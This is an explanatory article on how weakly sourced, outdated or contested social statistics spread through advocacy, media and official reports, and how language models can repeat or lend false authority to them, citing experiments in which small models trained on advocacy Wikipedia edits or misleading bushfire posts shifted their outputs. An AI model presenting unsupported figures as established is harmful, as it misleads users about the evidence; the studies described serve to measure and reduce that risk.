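# Language models and weakly sourced social statistics in policy debates

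## What is a weakly sourced statistic, and what could a language model do with it?

A weakly sourced figure is a number whose original study is missing, does not support it, or measured something else. Such figures lack provenance, meaning a record of who produced them, from what data and by what method. They are common in public debate about violence, poverty and crime. Green (2010), who worked at the charity Oxfam, described the temptation to use them in *Are women really 70% of the world's poor?* He wrote that advocates are rewarded for "killer facts", and that when he challenged a colleague at another organisation about a number on Bolivia, she told him it was "politically true". Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from the reports, speeches and news stories in which these numbers appear, and people then ask those chatbots policy questions.

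One example of a weakly sourced statistic is the claim that 70% of the world's poor are women. Greenberg (2014), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found it on the website of the relief charity CARE International, six years after CARE had sent its member organisations memos telling staff not to use it. Suppose that a company trains a model on a copy of that page collected by its web crawler, and that a student preparing for a debate asks the resulting chatbot about the figure. The chatbot replies that, according to the United Nations, about 70% of the world's poor are women. Nobody in this hypothetical case has to act in bad faith for the student to end up with a number that sounds better founded than it is.

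### Four different problems

The 70% figure has no traceable source. It appears in the foreword of UNDP's *Human Development Report 1995*, an annual volume from the UN's development agency, and again in the overview. Greenberg found nothing in the report's tables that splits the very poor by sex. Inge Kaul, who directed the report, told him that one could infer the number from gaps in earnings. UN statisticians disagreed, and a former head of the UN's statistical services called the figure "inexplicable except as a mistake". The economist Martin Ravallion, on the site Economics and Poverty, recalls asking the report's statistician about it and still describes its origin as a mystery. Hillary Clinton used the figure in Beijing four months after the report came out, and Carly Fiorina, who later ran for the Republican presidential nomination, used it on television in 2014. It is a zombie statistic,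 meaning one that keeps circulating after statisticians have shown that it lacks support.

Sometimes a statistic comes from a sound source but is described wrongly. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, police in New South Wales reported taking legal action against 183 people, 24 of whom were charged over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, quote Facebook posts from the same month that turned this into "183 arsonists". The claim suited people who wanted to play down climate change as a cause of the fires, much as the poverty figure suited people raising money for women's programmes. Professional newsrooms also make this mistake. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact, in *The number of women and girls killed by men is not rising* (2026), criticised a BBC headline about a rise in suicides after domestic abuse. The recorded number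 had gone up, but the official report attributed this mostly to better identification of cases.

A figure can also be correct when first published and later become outdated. British campaigners have long said that a partner or former partner kills two women a week in England and Wales. Full Fact's *How many women die every year due to domestic violence?* (2013) traced the claim to official data for 2004/5, when the count was 105 women. By 2011/12 it was 88, or 1.7 a week. For the year to March 2025, ONS, the UK's statistics office, reports that partners or ex-partners killed 40% of adult female homicide victims, which is about 54 women, or one a week. That number may rise, since 23% of the killings of women had no charged suspect when ONS did its analysis. Even if partners or ex-partners committed all of those killings, the total would be about 85, well short of two a week.

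Women's Aid, a domestic abuse charity, now says "at least one woman" a week. A campaigner quoted by The Independent during the Brexit years was still saying two. Ingala Smith (2021), a founder of the Femicide Census, reports that men in the UK have killed an average of one woman every three days since 2009, or a little over two a week. Her count includes relatives, acquaintances and strangers as well as partners, and she calls the old slogan about partners inaccurate. A hurried reader who compared the slogan with her total would wrongly conclude that it still holds.

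The last problem is the contested statistic, a quantity for which competent studies give different values, usually because they define or measure it differently. Nobody has made a mistake. Between 2021 and 2023, the FBI identified 40 "active shooter" incidents in the United States that ended in a mass killing. The Gun Violence Archive, a non-profit group, counted 1,965 mass shootings in the same period. The archive includes any incident in which at least four people other than the shooter were shot, whether or not anybody died. Both counts have a named author and a stated method, so neither is weakly sourced, but they mislead when someone quotes them without their definitions. Most people would take 1,965 mass shootings to mean 1,965 massacres, while the FBI's count leaves out a great many people who were shot and wounded.

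Surveys of violence can also measure either prevalence, the share of a population that has experienced something within a stated period, or incidence, the number of events. ONS's *Domestic abuse prevalence and trends, England and Wales* (2025) puts the prevalence of domestic abuse at 7.8% of people aged 16 and over, or 3.8 million people, in the year to March 2025. A woman whose partner assaulted her twenty times that year adds one to this total but would add twenty to a count of assaults. In BBC News' *One in eight women assaulted, abused or stalked, ONS says*, one charity's head of research objected that women suffer more repeat abuse than men, so prevalence can understate the gap between them.

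### Why "unsourced" does not mean "false"

A missing source removes a reason to believe a number without giving a reason to believe the opposite. PRB, a population research organisation, discusses the claim that women own less than 2% of the world's land. No research supports this figure, and nobody could currently verify it because complete global data do not exist. Women do own less land than men, though. Across ten African countries, 39% of women and 48% of men reported owning land alone or jointly, while 12% of women and 31% of men reported owning it alone. Someone who rejected the 2% figure and concluded that the ownership gap was a myth would be wrong.

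Showing that the 70% figure was wrong, and not just unsupported, took separate work. Greenberg recounts how Alain Marcoux, a demographer at the UN's food agency, worked out in 1997 what the figure would imply. Campaign material put the number of poor people at 1.3 billion. If 70% were female, there would be 910 million poor women and girls and 390 million poor men and boys, a difference of 520 million. Poor families have roughly as many sons as daughters, so nearly all of the extra females would have to be adults. Marcoux calculated that there would be almost five poor women for every poor man, a ratio nobody had ever observed on any significant scale.

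According to the World Bank, household surveys suggest that poverty is split about evenly between women and men. The bank also cautions that these surveys measure poverty by household and treat all members as equally poor, so they would not detect women in poor families getting less food or money than men. People who correct the 70% figure rarely mention this limitation. The best reply to the student would therefore be that the 70% figure has no known source and is very unlikely to be right, that household data suggest about 50%, and that those data cannot show how poverty is divided between individuals.

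### How a figure gets into an answer

Developers build a chatbot in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts each next word in an enormous body of text from the words before it, and the training software adjusts the model whenever a prediction is off. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) traces many chatbot errors to this process, in which the model produces what is statistically likely and no step checks a claim against the world. A sentence repeated on thousands of pages becomes easy to predict, regardless of who wrote it first.

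Anthropic (2026) states in its summary of the training data for Claude Opus 5 that its crawlers may encounter "most forms of publicly available online data", which includes both campaign pages and the articles that debunk them. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) estimated that about 46,000 documents in Dolma, a public collection of pretraining text, support a link between vaccines and autism, with a supporting share of 31%. Training on such a collection exposes a model to both the claim and its rebuttals.

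In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied 125 Wikipedia edits by a volunteer group that adds animal-welfare material to articles on subjects such as fast-food chains and politicians. They trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, on text from those edits. On a standard measure of prediction error for animal-welfare text, where lower is better, the model scored 8.4, against 11.9 before the extra training and 12.4 for a copy trained on random Wikipedia passages. The effect is real, but the finding is modest. Any writing about animal welfare might have done the same, the test measured prediction and not what a chatbot tells people, and one of the three authors belongs to the volunteer group. The edits were also properly sourced. Still, the experiment shows that advocates can influence a model through Wikipedia, whatever material they add.

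Tian and Rizoiu also tested how the bushfire posts affected a model's written answers. They gave a Qwen3.5 model extra training on the misleading posts, on corrected versions, or on neutral text, then asked for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. The model trained on the misleading posts asserted that there had been arrests for arson in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Most of the prompts did not mention arson. The posts made up 1.76% of the training text, a far larger share than any single rumour would have in a crawl of the web, so the result shows that misleading posts can affect a model's answers this way, but not how often they do.

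In post-training, which follows pretraining, developers train the model further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own attempts. This shapes the length and tone of its responses and how much it hedges. Depending on this training, the model might present a statistic it learned in pretraining as a flat "70%" or as "a widely repeated figure with no known source".

The remaining route is retrieval, in which software gives the model documents when a user asks a question, often from a web search, and the model writes its answer from them. A figure can reach the user this way even if it wasn't in the model's training data. Shao reports that in February 2025 Google's AI Overview presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact, and cited it. Retrieval gives the reader a link that helps them trace a figure's source, but the link also makes a bad figure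 look properly referenced.

### Repetition, laundering and amplification

Three different complaints about chatbots tend to run together here, and they need different evidence.

Repetition means that a model's answer presents as true a weakly sourced figure from its training data or a retrieved document. A single answer is enough to show repetition, but an answer that mentions the figure only to reject it doesn't count. Searching answers for the exact number will miss some cases. In the bushfire experiment, only seven of the 15 arson answers gave the figure 183. Others repeated the same untrue story with 133, 18 or 13 arrests.

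Laundering means that a model's answer makes a figure seem more authoritative than its source warrants, for example by dropping a qualification or adding a citation that does not support it. Establishing this requires comparing the answer with the source. For example, the imaginary chatbot's "according to the United Nations" is accurate, because a UN agency did print the figure, but it misleads readers about the evidence, and they can tell only by opening the 1995 report and looking for the missing table. Laundering does not require a false statement. In *Large Language Models as Information Sources*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed health professionals and people with lived experience answers from ChatGPT and Google AI Overview on subjects including partner violence. Participants complained of exaggeration, missing details and outdated conclusions, as well as falsehoods.

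*LaunderBench* (2026) makes this comparison in a controlled test. It keeps the number the same, changes the chain of sources behind it, and checks whether the model still calls the number established when the chain leads back to a weak origin. Results varied greatly between models. GPT-5.5, o3 and the Claude models in the test rejected the weak chains and accepted most of the sound ones. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, treated between 13 and 21 of 30 weak-origin items as established on each of several further sets.

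A related property is calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the statements to which it assigns 80% confidence are true.

Amplification is the largest charge and the hardest to prove. It means that more people encounter or believe a figure than would have without the model, so proving it requires a comparison with a world without the model. Collecting bad answers doesn't provide that comparison, because the student who asked the chatbot would otherwise have searched the web and might have found the same charity page. *The Chat Chamber Effect* makes this kind of comparison on a small scale. Its participants looked up how many LGBTQIA+ people had held elected office in India and in Ireland, some using ChatGPT 3.5 and a control group using Google search. ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, and a claim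 about a whole society would also require evidence on how many people ask such questions and what they would have read instead.

A chatbot could also shrink the audience for the 70% figure by telling people that it has no source. Repeated citation can make an unsupported finding look established, which is known as the woozle effect, and this can happen without language models. A first lady, a president of the World Bank and a US Treasury secretary had all used the 70% figure in speeches before ChatGPT was released.

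## How does a weak figure become an accepted one?

In *Winnie-the-Pooh*, Pooh and Piglet track an unknown animal, a woozle, around a clump of trees. The further they walk, the more tracks they find, until Christopher Robin explains that they have been following their own footprints. At a criminology conference in Philadelphia in November 1979, Beverly Houghton borrowed the name to criticise a picture of the typical wife-beater that she thought rested on almost no research. Many writers now credit the term "woozle effect" to the sociologist Richard Gelles, who used it in print in 1980, although Houghton's use came earlier.

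Gelles used his own work as an example. For *The Violent Home* (1974), he had interviewed members of 80 families, some chosen because the police or a social agency already suspected violence, and he warned readers that the sample was small and unrepresentative. Murray Straus, a colleague who wrote the book's foreword, cited the findings elsewhere without the warning. The popular book *Wife Beating* (1977) then cited both men. Anyone who checked its references would have found two sources that agreed, but both relied on the same small study.

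Figures quoted in parliaments and UN speeches have usually appeared in an official report first, and everyone who repeated them along the way could point to a source. A researcher reports a finding with its limits, a second writer cites it without them, and others cite the second writer. Then a ministry or an international agency puts the number in a report, and from that point people cite the agency.

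### How the qualifications disappear

Sometimes a small change of wording is enough. The sociologist Joel Best opens *Damned Lies and Statistics* (2001) with a claim he found in a student's dissertation proposal, that the number of American children killed with guns had doubled every year since 1950. The student had copied it correctly from a 1995 journal article. The article's author had garbled a sentence from the Children's Defense Fund, an advocacy group, which had written that the annual number had doubled since 1950. Best calculated that if one child had died in 1950, doubling every year would have meant more than 35 trillion deaths in 1995.

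Readers can reject that number without seeing the original source. Most figures are still believable after losing their qualifications, as happened with one from a 101-word letter that the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed in January 1980. Jane Porter and Hershel Jick, of Boston University Medical Center, had looked through the records of 39,946 hospital patients, 11,882 of whom had received at least one narcotic. They found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it, or about one in 3,000. As Slate's *Bad Footnotes Can Be Deadly* (2017) points out, the letter did not define addiction, and hospital staff controlled the patients' access to the drugs. It was very weak evidence about people who took painkillers at home for months.

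In 2017 David Juurlink of the University of Toronto and his colleagues published an audit of the letter's citations up to March of that year. They found 608, with a sizable increase after the painkiller OxyContin came on the market in 1995. More than 70% used the letter as evidence that addiction was rare, according to The Washington Times (2017), and 491 did not mention that the patients were in hospital. Descriptions of the letter also became grander. *Scientific American* called it "an extensive study" in 1990, and *Time* called it "a landmark study" in 2001.

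How much harm this did is less certain. CBS News quoted Juurlink as saying it was "difficult to overstate the role of this letter" in persuading doctors. Becker and Fiellin (2017), in *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis*, thought the letter alone was unlikely to have had a profound effect on patient care. The audit cannot settle this because it counted citations, not prescriptions. Company documents released through lawsuits do show that the industry used the letter. Gupta, Chernesky and colleagues (2024), in *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence*, searched an archive of these documents for 15 articles that supported the industry's claims, including Porter and Jick's letter, and found 3,666 documents citing them. One was a template from Purdue, OxyContin's maker, for answering doctors who worried about addiction. It misdescribed how long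 the patients in the letter had taken the drugs.

### When an official body repeats the number

The opioid letter also shows how an official endorsement can help a citation spread. In 1990 a World Health Organization expert report on palliative care cited the letter but mistyped its title, "Addiction Rare in Patients Treated With Narcotics", as "Addiction *Rate* in Patients...". The Norwegian anthropologist Ole Bjorn Rekdal told Slate that the new word suggested precise calculation. The same mistake then appeared in scientific papers, evidence reviews and textbooks. Their writers probably copied the reference from the WHO report, or from someone who had copied it, without opening the letter. Until 2010 they would have had to go to a library to read it, because the journal's online archive went back only to 1993. Slate cites a study of how typos spread through bibliographies, which concluded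 that researchers copy at least 70% of their citations from other people's reference lists.

Official figures have played an even larger role in debates about human trafficking. For *Measuring Human Trafficking*, a report for the Vera Institute of Justice in New York, Weiner and Hala (2008) searched Google for texts on the subject and followed their references. They found 114 estimates of the number of victims in 45 publications from 1990 to 2006. Only one of the publications was an original study, a 2004 report from the University of California, Berkeley, based on a survey of 49 service providers, eight case studies and 131 incidents reported in the US press.

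For the other 113 estimates, Weiner and Hala recorded how fully each source was cited. Fourteen per cent had no source, 15% were attributed only to an agency, often just "the U.S. government", and 16% were attributed to an agency with a date, so nearly half lacked a full reference. The largest group, 40%, had a full reference to a US government report.

Those reports, where the trail of citations ended, were themselves poorly sourced. The State Department's baseline drew on accounts from news media, campaign groups and international organisations, and the single analyst who compiled it did not fully document the work. Some of those accounts may have repeated earlier official estimates, but outsiders cannot check. The department's figure for people trafficked into the United States each year fell from 50,000 to as low as 14,500 over about a decade, according to *Zombie Statistics*, an article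 in the libertarian magazine Reason. Officials attributed such revisions to better methods but did not explain what had improved.

Weiner and Hala's sample was not random, and their audit measured sourcing, so it does not show which estimates were too high or too low. Weak sourcing persisted after the audit, however. In *Use and Misuse of Research in Books on Sex Trafficking*, Fedina (2015) reviewed 42 recent books and found that the vast majority relied on data that had not been produced rigorously.

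Weiner and Hala also noticed writers presenting estimates of people *at risk* as counts of victims. In a later American example, the named source changed as well. In 2015 Joyce Beatty, a Democratic member of Congress, said that 300,000 children a year were at risk of commercial sexual exploitation. The *New York Times* named the Department of Justice as her source. Fox News raised the number to 400,000 and credited the Department of Health and Human Services. *Reason* reports that both numbers came from one paper, based on decades-old data, whose lead researcher no longer stands by its conclusions.

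Occasionally a chain of citations leads to no study. In an article reprinted by the Daily Times, Kathryn Moeller describes looking for the study behind a popular claim that women put 90% of their income back into their families. The US State Department cited the World Bank. The World Economic Forum cited the Nike Foundation. Neither the foundation nor the UN's food agency cited a study.

### Two campaign figures traced to their origin

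The claim that women own 1% of the world's property can be traced through every stage of the process. Some versions use 2%, and some refer to land instead of property. The sociologist Philip Cohen followed it backwards in HuffPost's *Stop That Feminist Viral Statistic Meme*. People were tweeting it on International Women's Day in 2011. Robin Morgan had printed it in 1984 on the first page of her anthology *Sisterhood Is Global*, citing a UN development paper that only restated it. A 1980 UN conference report had a footnote to a 1978 issue of *Women at Work*, a journal of the International Labour Organization. Cohen found the oldest version in an editor's introduction in that issue, which said that women possessed less than a hundredth of world property "according to some estimates". The editor did not identify the estimates, and by 1984 the claim was being printed without that qualifier.

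The editor, Krishna Ahooja-Patel, sketched her method in a book almost thirty years later. She first explained the slogan's claim that women receive a tenth of the world's income. Women made up a third of the formal workforce and, according to data from "several countries", earned 10% to 30% less than men in the low-level jobs they held. From this she assumed that women's average income was one third of men's. Cohen says she then multiplied a third by a third to get 11%, and rounded down to 10%.

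Even if we accept Ahooja-Patel's assumptions, her calculation is wrong. Suppose one woman earns $1 and two men earn $3 each. The woman is a third of the workforce and earns a third of a man's wage, but she receives $1 of the $7, which is 14%. If she earned 30% less than each man, her share would be 26%. The property figure had even less support. Ahooja-Patel assumed that women with such low wages had nothing left to invest.

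Better data on land arrived much later. The averages for ten African countries given earlier come from research by the economist Cheryl Doss. IFPRI (2014), a food policy research institute, found no more evidence for a figure of 15% for Africa south of the Sahara than for the global 2%. Doss, Meinzen-Dick and colleagues, in *Women in agriculture*, brought together national surveys that asked who in a household holds its farmland. These are the African results, as shares of land area:

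| Country and survey date | Women alone | Men alone | Jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, 2010 | 4% | 87% | 9% |
| Niger, 2011 | 9% | 62% | 29% |
| Ethiopia, 2011–12 | 15% | 45% | 39% |
| Tanzania, 2010–11 | 16% | 44% | 39% |
| Uganda, 2009–10 | 18% | 34% | 48% |
| Malawi, 2010–11 | 40% | 42% | 18% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the Ethiopian survey counted registered land and the Nigerian one counted land that a person had the right to sell or use as collateral. Still, the slogan's figure is too low in all six countries, though only slightly in Nigeria, and it doesn't show the difference between Nigeria and Malawi. Doss and colleagues point out that if "own" means having one's name on a formal title, women might own only 1% or 2% of the land, but men would also own only a small fraction, because so much farmland has no title. A global figure for women is therefore of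 little use for measuring inequality without the figure for men.

The campaign One Billion Rising took its name from the claim that a third of the world's women have been, in the words of Full Fact's *Women's rights* (2013), "beaten, coerced into sex or abused in some way". The campaign cited a 2003 report from UNIFEM, then the UN's fund for women, but Full Fact traced the number to a 1999 paper by the Center for Health and Gender Equity. That paper had averaged polls from different countries, some dating back to 1982, with national results ranging from 10% to over 50%. The polls covered women whom a male partner had physically harmed, a narrower group than the campaign described.

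The campaign turned a third into a billion by halving a world population of 6 billion and dividing by three. This inflates the total by applying a result for adult women to every girl, including babies. It also uses an outdated population figure, which lowers the total. The original third was an average of whatever polls existed, not a worldwide survey, and in 1999 nobody had good grounds for confidence in it. Yet the World Health Organization's current estimates, which draw on far more surveys and use a different definition, are also nearly one in three.

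### Why people keep using them

Weak figures stay in use partly because few people gain from correcting them. In a 1971 essay, "The Vitality of Mythical Numbers", the policy analyst Max Singer examined the belief that heroin addicts in New York City stole between $2 billion and $5 billion of property a year. The usual calculation assumed 100,000 addicts who each needed $30 a day, or about $1.1 billion a year in total. Since a dealer in stolen goods pays perhaps a quarter of their value, the addicts would have to steal over $4 billion worth. Singer instead added up what thieves could plausibly be taking from the city's shops, homes and pedestrians. He found it hard to get above half a billion dollars, even when he attributed nearly all of the theft to addicts.

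The higher number helped anyone asking for money for police or treatment clinics. Peter Reuter, an economist who returned to Singer's subject in 1984, argued that many people have an interest in keeping such figures high and no one has an interest in keeping them accurate.

Best is more sympathetic to activists. When they first draw attention to a problem, reporters ask how big it is. Usually nobody has counted, so the activists guess, and they tend to guess high because they spend their days with the worst cases and believe the public is ignoring them. The reporter now has a number and a person to attribute it to. Other reporters use the number too, since there is no official count to contradict it.

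Legislators add to the demand for figures. Weiner and Hala describe lawmakers who wanted evidence on trafficking, preferably numbers, to help them shape and argue for their policy proposals. According to *Reason*, local governments also had a motive to keep repeating frightening figures while federal grants were available. The magazine has its own politics and chose examples that suit a case against regulation, but its best one is hard to dispute. The claim that Americans use 500 million plastic straws a day, which spread as cities and the British government were planning bans, came from a telephone survey by a nine-year-old boy. *The Washington Post* noted this, but another part of the paper used the figure again days later.

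One British claim popular with critics of the welfare state is that there are "four generations of families where no-one has ever had a job". Genschel and Ziegler, in *Zombie Statistics*, a presentation about a university course, set it alongside the claim that we use only 10% of our brains. They gave students two studies of the British claim that used completely different methods, one of them drawing on a long-running national household survey. Neither study supported the claim.

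### Is a rough number better than none?

Campaigners have a serious defence for using weak figures, which is that the harms they work on are hidden and official counts miss most of them. Weiner and Hala explain that trafficking is hard to count because captors isolate their victims and tell them the authorities will deport them, some victims do not know that anyone has broken the law, and police who do find them may record a case of smuggling or prostitution. A low count can mean that nobody has looked. The criminologist Amy Farrell told Congress that in 1990 most local police forces in the United States had never heard of "hate crime". After federal training, they were identifying nearly 8,000 cases a year. If campaigners had waited for good data before asking for that training, police might never have collected it.

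The fact that victims hide is a good reason to treat official counts as minimums, but it does not support any particular larger number. If police identify 1,000 victims, the true total might be 2,000 or 200,000.

Without a full count, researchers can still estimate a figure rather than make one up or give none. In the mid-2000s the International Labour Organization estimated that at least 12.3 million people were in forced labour, at least 2.5 million of them through trafficking. It adapted a method that ecologists use to count animals, in which two teams search separately for reported cases and then compare lists. If one team finds 100 cases, the other finds 80, and 40 are on both lists, then the second team has found 40% of the first team's cases. If the searches are independent, it has probably found about 40% of all reported cases, which would put the total at about 200. The result is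 rough and leaves out cases that nobody reported, but others can see how the researchers got it and challenge their assumptions.

Doss argues that unsupported numbers damage the causes they are meant to help, because advocates lose credibility and cannot measure change. There is some evidence for the loss of credibility. Christina Hoff Sommers, of the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank, put the property claim at the top of her list in *6 Feminist Myths That Will Not Die* and used it to argue that much of what people hear about the plight of American women is false. The trafficking researcher Furlong (2026), in a serious article mockingly titled *One Hundred Trillion People Are Sex Trafficked Every 0.00025 Seconds*, warns that exaggeration makes the public sceptical and steers money towards sensational cases. But neither Doss nor Furlong measures the loss of trust. Doss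 names Oxfam among the groups that often repeated the land figure, though PolitiFact's *Do women own 1% of world's land* reports that she criticised the figure on an Oxfam blog.

Her point about measurement is stronger, because it does not depend on how the public reacts. Suppose a government changes its inheritance law and, ten years later, twice as many women own land. A campaign that has been quoting 1% since 1978 cannot detect the improvement, or show that a neighbouring country has made no progress, because the figure did not come from a measurement that anyone could repeat. Doss suggests making the general claim in words and then giving a number for a place with data. For example, women own less land than men, and in Senegal 11% of women and 28% of men report owning some.

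## Why do surveys of the same violence give such different numbers?

Tracing a figure to its original study does not settle a contested statistic, such as the number of rapes in the United States. The US government runs two large surveys that ask about rape. Tapp and Coen (2025), in *Criminal Victimization, 2024*, estimated for the Bureau of Justice Statistics, the Justice Department's statistics agency, that 389,370 people aged 12 or over were victims of rape or sexual assault in a year. Leemis, Zhang Kudon and colleagues (2025), in *The National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey*, estimated for CDC, the US public health agency, that 1,362,000 women experienced rape over 12 months in roughly the same period. The Justice Department's number also includes men and boys, as well as sexual assaults short of rape, so the surveys are further apart than the two totals suggest.

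### Definitions and question wording

Estimates of how many women have experienced rape depend on which acts are counted. CDC reports several lifetime figures from the same sample of 8,842 women. Of these women, 16.1% had experienced completed forced penetration. The figure rises to 21.0%, CDC's estimate for rape, when it also includes attempts and penetration when the woman was too drunk or drugged to consent. It reaches 45.1% for contact sexual violence, a wider category that adds unwanted touching and sex that followed nonphysical pressure such as lies or repeated asking. All three figures are correct under their own labels, but a speaker who presented 45.1% as the share of women who had experienced rape would more than double CDC's estimate.

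Surveys with similar definitions can still disagree because of how they ask. The Justice Department's crime survey has gone through three versions since 1972 (Fisher and Gross, 2024). In the version used until 1991, interviewers asked about attacks and threats but not directly about rape, so a woman had to bring it up herself. In the early 1980s the psychologist Mary Koss and her colleagues developed behaviourally specific questions, which describe an act in plain words instead of using a label such as "rape". Critics, among them the social welfare scholar Neil Gilbert, argued that these questions counted conduct that was not criminal, because many women who answered yes to them did not say they had been raped when the same survey asked outright.

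The criminologist Bonnie Fisher could measure the effect of wording unusually well by comparing two similar surveys from the spring of 1997. The same polling firm conducted both by telephone, using trained female interviewers. The surveys covered national samples of 4,446 and 4,432 women at the same kinds of US colleges, with each sample spread over 233 colleges. Both asked about events since the start of the school year. A woman who said yes to a screening question then answered detailed questions about each incident, and the researchers used those answers to classify it.

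One survey had 12 behaviourally specific screening questions, including one about stalking. They described each form of penetration in anatomical terms and specified force or a threat of harm. The other survey took its seven screening questions from the national crime survey. The closest of them asked about being forced or coerced into "unwanted sexual activity", without saying what that meant. Fisher (2004), in *Measuring Rape Against Women*, gives these results, as shares of the women in each sample:

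| | Behaviourally specific questions | Crime-survey questions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed rape | 1.66% (74 women) | 0.16% (7 women) | about 10 |
| Attempted rape | 1.10% (49 women) | 0.18% (8 women) | about 6 |
| Threat of rape | 0.31% (14 women) | 0.07% (3 women) | about 4 |

The tenfold ratio is imprecise because it depends on seven women in one of the samples, but chance cannot explain the gap. Fisher's paper reports a test statistic of 248 for completed rape, which must be a mistake. Recalculating it from the percentages gives about 7.5, still far above the usual threshold of about 2. The difference in definitions does not explain the gap either, because the survey modelled on the crime survey defined rape more widely, including psychological coercion, yet found fewer cases.

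Besides their wording, the two surveys differed in the letters they sent women before the calls. One letter was about "unwanted sexual experiences" and the other was about "criminal victimization". In her journal article *Effects of Survey Question Wording on Rape Estimates* (2009), Fisher acknowledges that the letters may have contributed to the gap, because women who received the second letter may have reported only what they thought of as crimes. The detailed questions about incidents also differed. Fisher has a partial answer to both this problem and Gilbert's objection. Nearly half of the women whom the behaviourally specific survey classed as victims of completed rape said they considered the incident a rape, and counting only those women still gives a rate several times that of the other survey.

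The second stage also mattered a great deal. In the behaviourally specific survey, respondents reported 325 incidents in answer to the rape screening questions. After the detailed questions, Fisher's team classified only 90 of these as completed, attempted or threatened rape. Another 155 were some other kind of sexual victimisation, and 80 lacked enough information to classify. Other screening questions, such as those on unwanted touching, picked up 109 incidents that did meet the definition of rape. A survey that treated every yes to a rape question as a rape would have counted some incidents wrongly and missed others.

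### Memory, privacy and the purpose of the survey

People are often unsure when something happened. They may recall an assault from 15 months ago as having happened within the past year, an error that survey researchers call telescoping. Going by CDC's results, about 210 of every 1,000 women would report having been raped at some point in their lives, and 11 would report it in the past 12 months. If three of those 11 were describing something slightly older, the true annual rate would be 0.8%, not 1.1%. Forgetting lowers the reported rate, and people forget more over longer periods.

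Repeat interviews give the crime survey some protection against telescoping. Its interviewers question household members up to seven times over three and a half years, each time about the previous six months. After the first interview, they can ask what has happened since the last visit and check whether the person already mentioned a crime. CDC questions each person once, about the past 12 months and about their whole life. Telescoping is therefore more likely to raise CDC's annual figure than the crime survey's. It has much less effect on CDC's lifetime figure, because a rape that a woman misdates by six months still happened in her lifetime.

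A short recall period creates another problem when the result is extrapolated to a longer period. Fisher's behaviourally specific survey found that 3.07% of women had experienced a completed, attempted or threatened rape in a little under seven months. She scaled this up to about 5% for a year, and then suggested that the share over a five-year college career might be between a fifth and more than a quarter. This last figure is mostly assumption rather than measurement. Fisher warned that it assumed a constant risk, including in the summer. Adding up annual rates also counts a woman twice if she is a victim in two different years.

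Answers also depend on who else can hear them. The first interview for the crime survey usually takes place at the respondent's home, and later ones happen there or by telephone. Interviewers speak to everyone in the household aged 12 or over, so a violent husband may answer the same questions as his wife and know what she was asked. For its survey, the CDC selects one adult per household. In the latest round, 97.7% of participants filled in the survey on the web, according to its methodology report (Smith, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The letters to each home described a study of health and injuries, and only the selected adult saw more specific warnings about the content.

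Answering on a screen probably increases disclosure. In a 1996 experiment, survey researchers Roger Tourangeau and Tom Smith found that people reported more illegal drug use when they entered their answers on a computer themselves than when an interviewer asked the questions. But a web survey does not guarantee privacy. CDC's *NISVS Frequently Asked Questions* lists reasons why victims may stay silent, including the fear that someone in the home will see their responses.

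The stated purpose of a survey also affects what people think is worth mentioning. A woman answering a crime survey may leave out a shove from her boyfriend because she doesn't think of it as a crime, even though the law may treat it as an assault. The CDC's survey opens with questions about headaches, sleep and other health topics before asking about violence. This probably makes people more willing to report such incidents, but, as with Fisher's letters, it is hard to separate the effect of a survey's purpose from the effect of its questions.

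### Who takes part

The Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS) and CDC both survey people in ordinary households and leave out prisons and other institutions. BJS surveys prisoners separately, as it announced in *BJS releases reports on sexual victimization in local jails and prisons*. CDC also leaves out homeless people, who may face a higher risk of violence than the people it surveys. The BJS crime survey includes people aged 12 and over, while CDC's starts at 18.

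A larger worry is that most people CDC invites do not take part. Its response rate was 16.5%, even though the first envelope contained a visible $5 bill and people who ignored the early invitations were later offered $40 to complete the main questionnaire. The crime survey's response rates are higher but falling. In the half of its 2024 sample that received the old questionnaire, 60% of eligible households took part, and 81% of eligible people in those households gave an interview. In 2025 the shares were 53% and 78%, so the survey interviewed only about four in ten of the people it sought.

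A low response rate biases a survey's result if victims are more or less likely than other people to answer. If victims were twice as likely to take part in CDC's survey, the true rate of rape would be about half the published one. The true rate would be about double if victims were half as likely to take part, because they wanted to avoid painful memories or a partner was watching them. Describing the study as one about health and injuries makes it less likely that victims signed up because of the topic, but people can still drop out when they reach the questions on violence.

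Statisticians can correct for some of the imbalance by giving more weight to the answers of underrepresented groups. CDC did this for age, sex, race and ethnicity, marital status and broad levels of education. After weighting, people without a high school diploma still made up 8% of the sample, compared with 10.8% of the population, and the poorest households were also underrepresented. Weighting by age or education cannot correct for a difference in response rates between victims and non-victims of the same age and education.

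### The two American surveys side by side

The newest crime survey figures come from Truman and Tapp (2026), in *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*. They report 804,180 rapes and sexual assaults in 2025, or 2.8 for every 1,000 people aged 12 or over. These are preliminary, and a lapse in government funding left the survey without interviews for October and November. CDC's newest figure is that 1.1% of women experienced completed or attempted rape in 12 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8% to 1.5%. These are the main differences in design:

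| | Crime survey | CDC survey |
|---|---|---|
| What the figure counts | Events: rapes and sexual assaults, including threats | People: women who experienced completed or attempted rape |
| Who answers | Everyone aged 12 or over in a household | One adult per household |
| Screening questions on rape | General, in the version used until 2024 | Many and behaviourally specific |
| Period | Previous six months, with repeat interviews | Previous 12 months and lifetime, asked once |
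| Setting | In person or by telephone | Almost all on the web |
| Stated subject | Crime | Health and injuries |
| Response | 53% of households, then 78% of the people in them (2025) | 16.5% |

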